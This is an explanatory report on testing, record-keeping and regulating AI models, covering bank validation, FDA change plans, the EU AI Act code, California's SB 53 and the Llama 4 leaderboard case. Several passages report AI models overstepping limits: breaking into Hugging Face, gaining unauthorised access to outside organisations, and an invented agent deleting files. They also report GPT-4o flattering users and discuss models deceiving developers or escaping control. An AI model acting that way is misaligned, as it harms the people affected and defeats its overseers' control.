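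Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate how likely small businesses are to default on a loan. The developers write down what the model is for, check their data and test the model, including on extreme inputs. Validators then examine the design and run further tests. They might notice that the data includes very few loans from a recession, and allow the model only for loans under $100,000 until the developers address this. Internal audit later checks whether the whole arrangement works, for example whether loan officers kept to the limit.

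Validators should generally have no part in developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passes. Developers may do some validation work, but an independent person has to review it critically and add to it. The regulators wanted "effective challenge", meaning informed criticism that leads to changes, and wrote that independence "is not an end in itself". They thought effective challenge required incentives, competence and influence. A bank can tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. It should give them explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and their manager needs enough standing to get faults fixed. If a model's flaws are too severe to repair, the bank should reject it.

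The regulators were also wary of relying on a model's users for criticism. Users rarely question a result that benefits them, and they may think a model is safe because business is going well. OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-4o when it let good A/B results outweigh its testers' doubts.

Checks continue once the model is in use. Staff verify the incoming data, log changes to the code, compare the model with alternatives and record how often people override it. Under the 2011 guidance, banks reviewed every model at least once a year and also validated material changes. Before an adjusted model replaced the old one, the bank compared the forecasts of both with real outcomes. If the adjusted model did no better, it probably needed more work.

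Back-testing compares forecasts with later outcomes. Suppose a trading model predicts that the bank will lose more than $10 million on one day in 100. Over 250 trading days, the bank should expect two or three such losses. If it has eight, the model is probably wrong, because eight or more would occur only about 0.4% of the time if the model were correct and the days were independent. If four of the eight fall in one week, the model may also be missing the way bad days cluster. OpenAI back-tested its deployment simulation by comparing forecast rates of misbehaviour with real ones, but most individual chatbot answers have no later outcome that shows whether they were good.

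### What the 2026 guidance changed

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation, monitoring and effective challenge but leaves banks much more discretion.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally people with no role in developing or using the model | People with enough independence to stay objective; the rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
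| How often | Review at least once a year; validate material changes | No fixed interval |
| Use before validation | If validation isn't feasible, for example for lack of data, and with other controls in place | Also possible for an urgent business need, with suitable controls |
| Severe flaws | Reject the model | No explicit instruction to reject |
| Internal audit | Should assess the whole framework | Generally assesses it where the bank includes audit in the process |
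| Failure to follow the guidance | Banks should bring their policies into line | No supervisory criticism for this alone |

The regulators' position on independence has changed less than it appears. In 2011, they already wanted independence judged by actions and outcomes, and in 2026 they still warn about conflicts of interest between developers and validators. But they no longer state the general rule that validators should have no stake in the result, so a bank that merges the two groups can now justify it more easily.

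Dropping the annual review is a larger change. A yearly minimum wastes effort on a stable, low-impact model and is far too infrequent for one that changes every month. However, it is easy to enforce, because an examiner only has to check the date of the last review. Under the new guidance, the examiner has to judge whether the bank's chosen interval suits the risk. The agencies can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models unsafely.

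The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and its third footnote excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies call these models "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls under their own risk management. Other kinds of AI remain in scope, so the guidance on validation covers a model that scores loan applications but not a generative chatbot that explains the decision to the applicant.

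American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to sort out the problems of AI agents themselves. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the exclusion, arguing that the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework, but stresses that AI may still need governance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, promised a request for information on how banks use AI. Such a request creates no rules, as The Daily Record (2026) explained in June. By September, Harker (2026) was arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

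The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' AI (the US government now calls AI "super intelligence"). The framework (OCC, 2026) recommends starting with what a system is allowed to do and matching the controls to the harm it could cause. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

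This framework is even less demanding than the April guidance. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no expectations for banks. The older principles of validation "may be instructive", but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks, for instance when an outside supplier keeps updating the model. That flexibility is practical, since a bank can't run a full validation every time a supplier changes something. But the bank also knows least about these models, so it has more reason than usual to want an independent check.

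### Approving changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most AI-enabled medical devices before they go on sale, and a significant change has traditionally required another submission. For machine-learning devices authorised in 2024, the median time from submission to decision was 162 days. A maker that significantly changes its software twice a year could therefore spend most of the year waiting for decisions.

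A predetermined change control plan avoids this by getting approval for future changes in advance. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should have three parts:

- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing each change, including the results it must achieve
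- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

The FDA reviews the plan once, along with the application to sell the device. The maker can then make any change the plan covers if it passes the agreed tests. The plan is in effect a series of small release checks with pass marks that the FDA has approved. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the FDA also explains which changes still need a new submission.

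### One change inside the plan and one outside it

Fibresolve software analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish this disease from more than 200 others and sometimes resort to a surgical biopsy. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a plan for later changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under that plan. Version 2 adds a second model that uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan. If the lung capacity is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

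The update had to meet the original targets of a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software leaves unflagged. Version 2 also had to be non-inferior to version 1, meaning that the results had to rule out a fall of more than 10 percentage points, a margin the plan had fixed in advance.

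| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals lie well above −10, so the update passed, but this doesn't prove that version 2 is better. The two versions gave different results for 10 of the 300 patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. On the thin-slice scans that Fibresolve is meant for, version 2 detected 23 of 40 cases and version 1 detected 22.

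A 10-point margin is generous. If version 2 had found three fewer patients than version 1 instead of three more, the interval would have been roughly −9.1 to +1.2, and the update would still have passed the comparison. But it would have found only 31 of 83 patients, which is not significantly above the 30% target at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.09). The fixed target can therefore block a bad update that passes the comparison. Comparing each update with the version the FDA originally authorised also prevents small losses from building up, which Google's comparisons between successive Gemini Flash models can't do.

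The evidence for version 2 has weaknesses. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve, and they tested the update on the same 300 patients they had used for version 1. This makes the comparison more precise, and none of those patients were in the training data, but the company already knew how version 1 had performed on them. A new group would have been more convincing. The patients came from two US centres, and about 86% were white. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lungs still worked well. The update still passed because it only had to avoid making the software much worse.

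Suppose, hypothetically, that IMVARIA wanted Fibresolve to predict how long a patient will live, a change outside the plan. This is realistic, since researchers have already used a related model to predict mortality. But the FDA authorised Fibresolve to help with diagnosis, and sensitivity and specificity for one disease don't show whether a survival forecast is accurate. IMVARIA would need a new submission even if the forecasts were excellent. It also couldn't use the plan to release a diagnostic update that failed the agreed tests, even if the plan described that type of update.

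### How many devices have a plan

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, had plans for changes approved in advance. More than half of the 28 were for radiology. The FDA finalised its first guidance on these plans only in December 2024, so the share may have risen since.

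These figures show how many makers have a plan, but not whether the plans make devices better or safer. The Fibresolve study shows that one maker could follow its plan, but it doesn't show that patients benefit. A better study would count missed diagnoses and false alarms in hospitals before and after each update, and compare devices that have plans with those that don't. Outsiders would struggle to do this from public records because only 49 of the 168 FDA summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity, which leaves most devices without a complete baseline.

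Supporters of the plans mostly point to the drawbacks of the alternative. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep useful improvements from patients. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* adds that a single approval is based on the assumption that the device will stay the same, which is a poor assumption for software that learns from new data. Both arguments are plausible. A maker that faces a five-month review may leave a known weakness in place, and patients can suffer from a delayed improvement as well as from a bad update.

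### Pass marks agreed between clinicians and developers

Chatbots that answer health questions do many more things than Fibresolve. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing them in three phases: while developers build the underlying model, while they turn it into a product, and after release. All but two of the paper's authors work for Google.

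In each phase, evaluators assess accuracy, safety and usefulness, because an answer can do well on one and badly on another. They use exam questions, AI graders and clinicians' reviews. The AI graders tend to give higher scores to long answers and to answers that resemble their own. Before a wide release, a hospital might also run a silent trial, in which the system works on real cases but nobody acts on its answers.

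In the proposal most relevant to release checks, Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues say that clinicians and developers should agree on numerical pass marks at each phase of the product, according to the clinical risk. They give no example values and reject universal ones. For a symptom checker, a team might require the product to recommend urgent care in at least 98% of test cases with warning signs such as crushing chest pain. It might also allow the product to send no more than 10% of mild cases to hospital, because otherwise a product could pass by recommending urgent care in every case.

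Clinicians can judge how harmful each mistake would be, and developers know what the test can measure. But the paper doesn't settle what happens if the two groups disagree, or who can refuse a release when the product falls short of the pass mark. It is a proposal, with no trial showing that jointly agreed pass marks lead to better decisions.

Disagreement among doctors is another difficulty. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues report that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30% to 40% or more. If two doctors agree on only 65% of answers, requiring a chatbot to match one of them 95% of the time sets a standard that the other doctor would fail. The team could apply the pass mark only to cases where a panel agrees. But this excludes the most uncertain cases, where patients may most need good advice, so the team should report results for those cases separately.

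### Models with too many uses to list

Validation in banks and change plans for medical devices both start from a stated purpose. A validator knows that a default model should predict defaults, and the FDA knows that Fibresolve should help diagnose one disease. Nobody can list every purpose of a general-purpose model.

Even a partial list soon becomes too long to test. Suppose a hospital assistant serves five kinds of user in ten specialties, with six tasks and four languages. That makes 1,200 combinations. To rule out a failure rate of 2% or more in a single combination with 95% confidence, testers need 149 answers without a failure. Testing all 1,200 takes about 179,000 answers. If a doctor takes three minutes to check each answer, each update requires almost 9,000 hours of checking.

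Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues would therefore test a selection of "critical user journeys", such as a member of the public checking symptoms or a doctor summarising notes. Ten of these would need about 1,500 answers and 75 hours. They also want testers to include common misuse, and they rely on monitoring after release to reveal what the selection missed. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but the pass marks cover only the selected uses. The flattery in GPT-4o could affect almost any conversation. A test of the symptom journey would have caught it only if some test patients had insisted on a mistaken explanation, such as indigestion for chest pain.

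Another response is to test what a system can do, since nobody can predict everything people will ask it. Srivastava wants independent testers to challenge the whole configured system, including its tools, permissions and safeguards. One of his example claims is that a server rejects refunds above a limit, whatever the model writes. A tester can check this with a few hundred attempts, without knowing every reason a customer might give for a refund. The OCC's advice to begin with permitted actions fits this approach.

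Restricting an assistant's actions works less well when its words cause the harm. A bank can stop its assistant from approving a loan, but the assistant may still persuade a customer to apply for an unsuitable one. The bank also depends on its supplier, which may not reveal the model's code, data or methods. A validation that was sound when the bank completed it may no longer hold after the supplier makes changes, as the faults in Claude's servers showed. In the April guidance, the agencies advise banks to keep monitoring the models they buy. Banks should do the same for generative AI, even though the guidance doesn't cover it.

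An AI laboratory could use a change plan for limited changes, such as a new system prompt or different server software. For each type of change, it could fix the tests and the largest acceptable loss in advance. A new model that may have unexpected abilities would still need a full review. The GPT-4o update is hard to place in either category. OpenAI could have described "add a reward based on user ratings" in a plan, and writing down the likely effects might have led somebody to ask whether users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. If nobody had asked, the update would have passed the plan's tests, as it passed OpenAI's.

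Independent validation is easier to transfer to AI companies because it depends mainly on people's powers and incentives. Google DeepMind already has separate testers for its release decisions. A laboratory could also give its testers the explicit authority that bank validators had under the 2011 guidance, and have auditors check whether managers act on the findings. The regulators suggested judging validators' influence by looking for cases where their work changed a model or its use. An AI company could publish the number of such cases each year without revealing any test questions.

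## EU and California law: what compliance staff must record and when

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires them to publish how they handle "catastrophic" ones. Because these models are general-purpose, both laws start from the severe harm a model could cause, whereas older rules for banks and medical devices can start from a model's stated purpose. Under both laws, companies mostly choose their own tests and thresholds and must be able to show they applied them.

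The detailed EU duties are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter covers the most advanced models, which the EU AI Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The code is voluntary, and a company may comply with the Act in another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), sets a threshold ten times higher and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

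Each law requires a framework, a document describing how the company manages these risks. EU reports go to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules. The main deadlines are:

| When | EU code | California's act |
|---|---|---|
| During development | Run lighter tests at trigger points, such as a stage of training or wider access | No fixed times |
| During internal use | Continue only if the risks are acceptable | Send the state a summary of any assessment of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
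| Before release | Complete a full risk assessment and give the AI Office a model report | Publish a transparency report summarising the assessments and results |
| Before a major change goes live | Repeat the assessment if the change undermines the case for accepting the risk | Publish a new report if the change is substantial |
| Every six months | Update the report on the company's most capable models, with exceptions | No duty |
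| Every year | Review the framework | Review the framework |
| After a serious incident | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Keeping records | 10 years from release for model documentation, 5 years for incidents | 5 years for the full text of anything redacted |

### The full assessment in the EU code

A company first identifies the risks its model could create. It must always consider four: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), large cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model, partly through open-ended exploration to look for unexpected behaviour, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

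Next, the company compares the model with the risk tiers in its framework. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. The company also needs a safety margin. Suppose its dangerous tier for cyberattacks begins when a model completes 50% of a set of attack tasks, and a new model completes 44%. If better tools have typically added ten points to earlier models after release, the company should treat the new model as having reached the tier. It must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or hold the model back.

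In the model report, the company explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, how it made that decision, and what conditions would make its reasoning fail. Listing those conditions in advance gives compliance staff something specific to watch for. The company also includes all relevant results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, requires a company to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's reasoning. Examples are further training, access to new tools, a serious incident or near miss, and the discovery that a test was poor. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market.

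These rules depend heavily on the company's own judgement. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so it might have concluded that no new assessment was needed. Flattery also isn't one of the four compulsory risks, although the code mentions public mental health among the subjects companies should consider.

A lighter procedure, suited to small updates, applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on short capability tests than the earlier one, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must not know of any other change that would materially increase the risk.

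### Outside evaluators and internal responsibility

For other models, qualified outsiders must also run evaluations before release. They must be independent of the company in finances, operations and management. If the company searches early and finds nobody suitable, it may continue without them, but it must count their absence as additional uncertainty.

The code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. That is about four weeks, longer than the average gap between Google's Gemini 4 releases, so a company releasing models that often might need the exemption for some of them.

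After a model's release, the code requires the company to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company can't retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These rights apply only to models on the market, so they wouldn't lift the ban on Transluce publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models.

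A committee of the company's board can oversee the process, while the heads of research or product own the risks their work creates. A separate executive with no responsibility for research or product development monitors those risks and conducts risk assessments. An audit function gives the board an independent opinion. A company that divides responsibilities this way is presumed to meet the code's requirement. The arrangement resembles the division between developers, validators and auditors in banks, although the code doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto.

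### Enforcement in December 2026

The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* notes that the rules become enforceable for older models only in 2027.

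The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and a recent Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, which the Office reportedly found insufficient.

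In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December it was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Faisal (2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*) reports that the decision could slip into January.

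Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One possible difficulty is that many duties apply to models on the market, whereas the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was internal.

The Commission's strongest power is to withdraw or recall a model, which its spokesman mentioned publicly in September (Cornelißen 2026: *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But it has few people to check what companies report. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. Uuk describes an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Inspectors will therefore often have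 to rely on a company's records, and can do little if those records are incomplete.

### California and risks from internal use

California's act requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes its thresholds, its use of outside evaluators and how it reviews its assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The act doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe any particular test. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

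The act concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The risk can come from a model that the company never releases.

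The framework has to cover the possibility that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The regular summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public can't obtain them under the state's records law. This gives the state some view of the period before release, when OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved. However, the act sets a schedule only for sending summaries of "any assessment", and the company decides how often to carry out an assessment.

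The act's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. Apart from a catastrophe, the only other reportable case is a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified, since nobody is known to have been hurt and it began during a cybersecurity evaluation. Under the EU code, companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten days, and serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within 15 days.

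Only California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with worldwide revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper arguing for stronger rules, objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The act does make whistleblower tips more likely by protecting safety staff who report serious dangers and requiring large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

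### OpenAI's framework for both laws

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet these requirements. The document is its official framework in California and a public summary of its framework in the EU. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's act. OpenAI Ireland Limited, overseen by its own board, is responsible for complying with the EU code.

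A risk assessment can draw on the model's evaluations, outside research, market analyses, expert opinion, experience with other models, monitoring after release and incident investigations. Before deployment, OpenAI uses the same mix of automated tests and slower expert checks as in its Preparedness Framework, then makes an overall judgement. The company treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold.

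OpenAI reviews the framework at least every 12 months. Senior safety, security, legal and executive staff can propose changes, and the legal department manages the process. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Irish company's board, and OpenAI publishes them within 30 days with a list of what changed and why.

The framework is weaker than the EU code in several places:

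- **Tests between full assessments:** The code commits companies to run lighter tests throughout a model's life. OpenAI "may from time to time" run them.
- **Outside evaluators:** The code normally requires them before release. OpenAI writes that it may seek outside advice, which can include independent evaluators.
- **Six-monthly updates:** The code excuses a company if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed. OpenAI excuses itself if capabilities haven't "materially" changed.
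- **Manipulation:** The code requires measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks. OpenAI gives three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, which it considers easier to address by monitoring after release.

OpenAI may have made firmer commitments in the full version, which the AI Office can read. California's act also gives OpenAI a reason to write cautiously in public, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. A promise to test "from time to time" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to test every month. Compliance staff therefore need an internal schedule more precise than the published one.

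### What a record needs

Someone may have to use a test record years later, after the people who made it have left. Suppose an AI coding agent deletes a customer's files and a regulator asks whether the developer had tested for this. An invented record might contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Agent 3.2, with an identifier for the exact weights |
| Configuration | System prompt 14, file and email tools on, high reasoning effort, server software 8.1 |
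| Test and grader | 1,500 tasks that tempt the agent to change files without permission; automated grader 5, with 200 grades checked by hand |
| Threshold | The upper end of the 95% interval must be below 1%; fixed on 2 March |
| Date of the test | 9 to 11 March |
| Result | 6 failures in 1,500 tasks (0.4%; 95% interval 0.1% to 0.9%) |
| Who ran it | A named member of the safety team, who did not help to train the model |
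| Who accepted the risk | A named vice-president, on 13 March, with reasons |
| When it stops being valid | After further training, a new tool or a change of system prompt |

The configuration shows whether the agent could delete files during the test. If engineers added the deletion tool in April, the March result is poor evidence about the accident. The two dates show that nobody relaxed the threshold after seeing the result.

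The number of tasks matters as much as the percentage. One failure in 250 tasks is also 0.4%, but its 95% interval reaches 2.2%, so that test would have failed. A record containing only "0.4%, passed" would not show the difference.

Whoever accepts the risk should have the authority to refuse it. Their recorded reasons should include any serious objection. Otherwise, a record of the GPT-4o decision could have listed the good A/B results and left out the testers' unease. Staff should also keep the test's inputs and outputs so that someone can regrade them if the grader turns out to be faulty.

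### When compliance data looks like an evaluation

A complete compliance file can still be poor evidence that one system is safer than another. Lin, Guo and colleagues argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) that people often use data collected for monitoring or compliance to support comparisons it cannot justify. In their main case, driverless cars, US companies must report certain crashes, but the federal data doesn't adjust for how far each company's cars have driven. A company with more cars on the road will tend to report more crashes even if its cars are safer.

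The same mistake is easy to make with AI assistants, as an invented example shows:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents in a month | 30 | 12 |
| Conversations | 60 million | 6 million |
| Reported incidents per million conversations | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Share of incidents that the company detects | 10% | 80% |
| Estimated incidents per million conversations | 5.0 | 2.5 |

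B looks safer when we compare only the number of reports. Adjusted for use, A looks four times as safe as B. But A's developer detects only a tenth of its incidents, and after we also adjust for detection, B looks twice as safe as A. In practice, neither developer would know its detection rate so exactly. Each could estimate it by having people search a random sample of conversations for incidents or by planting known failures for the monitors to find.

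Even the corrected rates may not give a fair comparison. If A answers homework questions while B edits company databases, B has far more chances to do damage in each conversation. The developers could compare failures per action, or only similar tasks. Lin and colleagues therefore propose an "evaluation contract", which starts with the claim somebody wants to make, then specifies what to measure, how to count use, which conditions the claim covers, how the system records events, and who controls the data.

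Neither law lists the amount of use among the required contents of an incident report. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report with anonymised totals. If incidents rise from 10 to 15 while use triples, the rate per use has halved, but readers would need separate usage figures to work this out. The totals could also make a developer that looks hard for incidents seem worse than one that barely looks.

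Companies usually have the best usage data, but they also have an interest in the conclusion. Lin and colleagues cite a study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars, which could compare crash rates because Waymo supplied the mileage. They recommend openness about methods and, where possible, independent replication. Their argument is convincing for driverless cars, but nobody has tried the proposed contract on chatbots or agents.

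Incident reports are useful even without usage figures. One break-in at Hugging Face showed that OpenAI's containment had failed, however many other tests had run without incident. A regulator needs the incident rate to decide whether a system is becoming safer or to compare two companies, but not to demand a fix.

### The burden of fuller records

Developers can avoid most of the extra work by having their testing software fill in the routine details. Suppose a company runs 200 tests for each release. At 45 minutes each, writing them up by hand would take 150 hours. If software recorded the version, configuration, dates and results, and a person spent five minutes checking each record, the total would fall to about 17 hours. People would still have to write the reasons for accepting a risk, but only for the few tests that could block the release.

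Usage counts are even easier to record. A counter for each version, type of task and day needs no personal data, and a company that never collected these figures can't easily reconstruct them later. The EU code similarly warns that relevant information about an incident may already be lost by the time a company learns of it.

Keeping whole conversations is harder to justify. Replayed customer conversations may contain a lot of private information, and a store of them is a target for thieves. The code requires companies to keep a detailed description of each evaluation for ten years, which is much less intrusive than keeping every conversation. A company could keep full transcripts of its invented tests, which rarely contain private information, and keep a small, protected sample of real conversations for a shorter time.

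Detailed records also create legal risk, because a written objection may later be used as evidence against the company. Managers may therefore prefer staff to raise doubts in a meeting rather than in writing. The record would then be much less useful to an investigator, who most needs to know what the company knew when it accepted the risk. The code allows some reductions in paperwork that don't have this drawback. Companies needn't repeat parts of an assessment that are still valid, and smaller ones can give less detail in their model reports.

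## Llama 4 and advertised accuracy: test results as marketing claims

An advertisement usually has room for only one number from a test, while a record kept for a regulator can include every detail. Readers tend to assume the number describes the product they can get and the use they have in mind. In 2025, Meta, which makes the Llama models, and Workado, a US software company, got into trouble because, in each case, one of those assumptions was wrong.

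### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. A version of it had already done very well on LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

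The entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a different model from the one people could download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests, and The Decoder (2025) found that its answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena added the released version, that version came 32nd. Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

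Meta explained that it had tuned the experimental version for conversation and that it tries out many versions of its models. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena didn't expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. But readers couldn't tell from the label that the result belonged to a different model from the one on offer. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy the way it expects companies to, and that Meta should have been more open about customising the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena changed its rules to prevent similar confusion. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said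 the company had "fudged" the results.

The second-place ranking was accurate for the model Meta entered. Meta could have prevented most of the confusion by adding that the downloadable version had not been ranked yet, but that would have made the ranking nearly useless as publicity for the release.

### Choosing the best of 27 versions

Meta had also privately tested many other versions on the leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million contests and 243 models and found 27 unnamed Meta models on the main leaderboard shortly before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 private models on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, while academic laboratories had none. A company didn't have to publish the scores of its private versions, so it could test many and reveal only the best.

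This produces a misleadingly high score even if all the versions are equally good. Every score contains some luck, because a model may happen to meet easy questions or generous voters. The standard error measures the typical size of that luck. If *n* equally good versions have independent, normally distributed errors, the best score will on average be

true score + *c* × standard error,

where *c* depends only on *n*. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. A single version has only about a 2% chance of scoring two standard errors too high, but with 27 versions there is a 46% chance that at least one of them will.

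Suppose a company tests 27 versions of a chatbot, each on its own random set of 400 questions, and every version would answer 80% correctly in the long run. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or two percentage points. The best version will score about 84% on average, and the company may advertise that figure in good faith. If all the versions answer the same questions, the overstatement is usually smaller, because an easy set raises every score together.

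Singh and colleagues tested the effect by entering the same model twice. The two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. A gap of 17 points or more would therefore occur by chance roughly a quarter of the time. With the same standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. On the leaderboard's scale, voters choose model A over model B with probability

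1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*) / 400)),

so a lead of 22 points means that A wins only about 53% of contests. That is a tiny advantage, but it can move a model up several places.

In practice, a company's versions differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best one is real. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger Aya model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and some of that gap was probably real. The paper's simulation of versions that differ in quality is harder to use because its reported results are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20. The researchers also didn't have the scores of Meta's private versions, so they couldn't calculate how much Meta gained.

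Private testing also gives a company more of the questions users ask. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture that was 70% leaderboard data. Its win rate on a test closely related to the leaderboard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. A company may therefore rank high partly because it knows what this leaderboard's users like to ask.

Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of Meta and Google that had complained to LMArena about how rarely its model appeared in contests. They disclose this, and their affiliation doesn't affect the arithmetic. They recommend that LMArena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, for example three. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, since a developer often finishes with several good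 candidates and has to choose among them.

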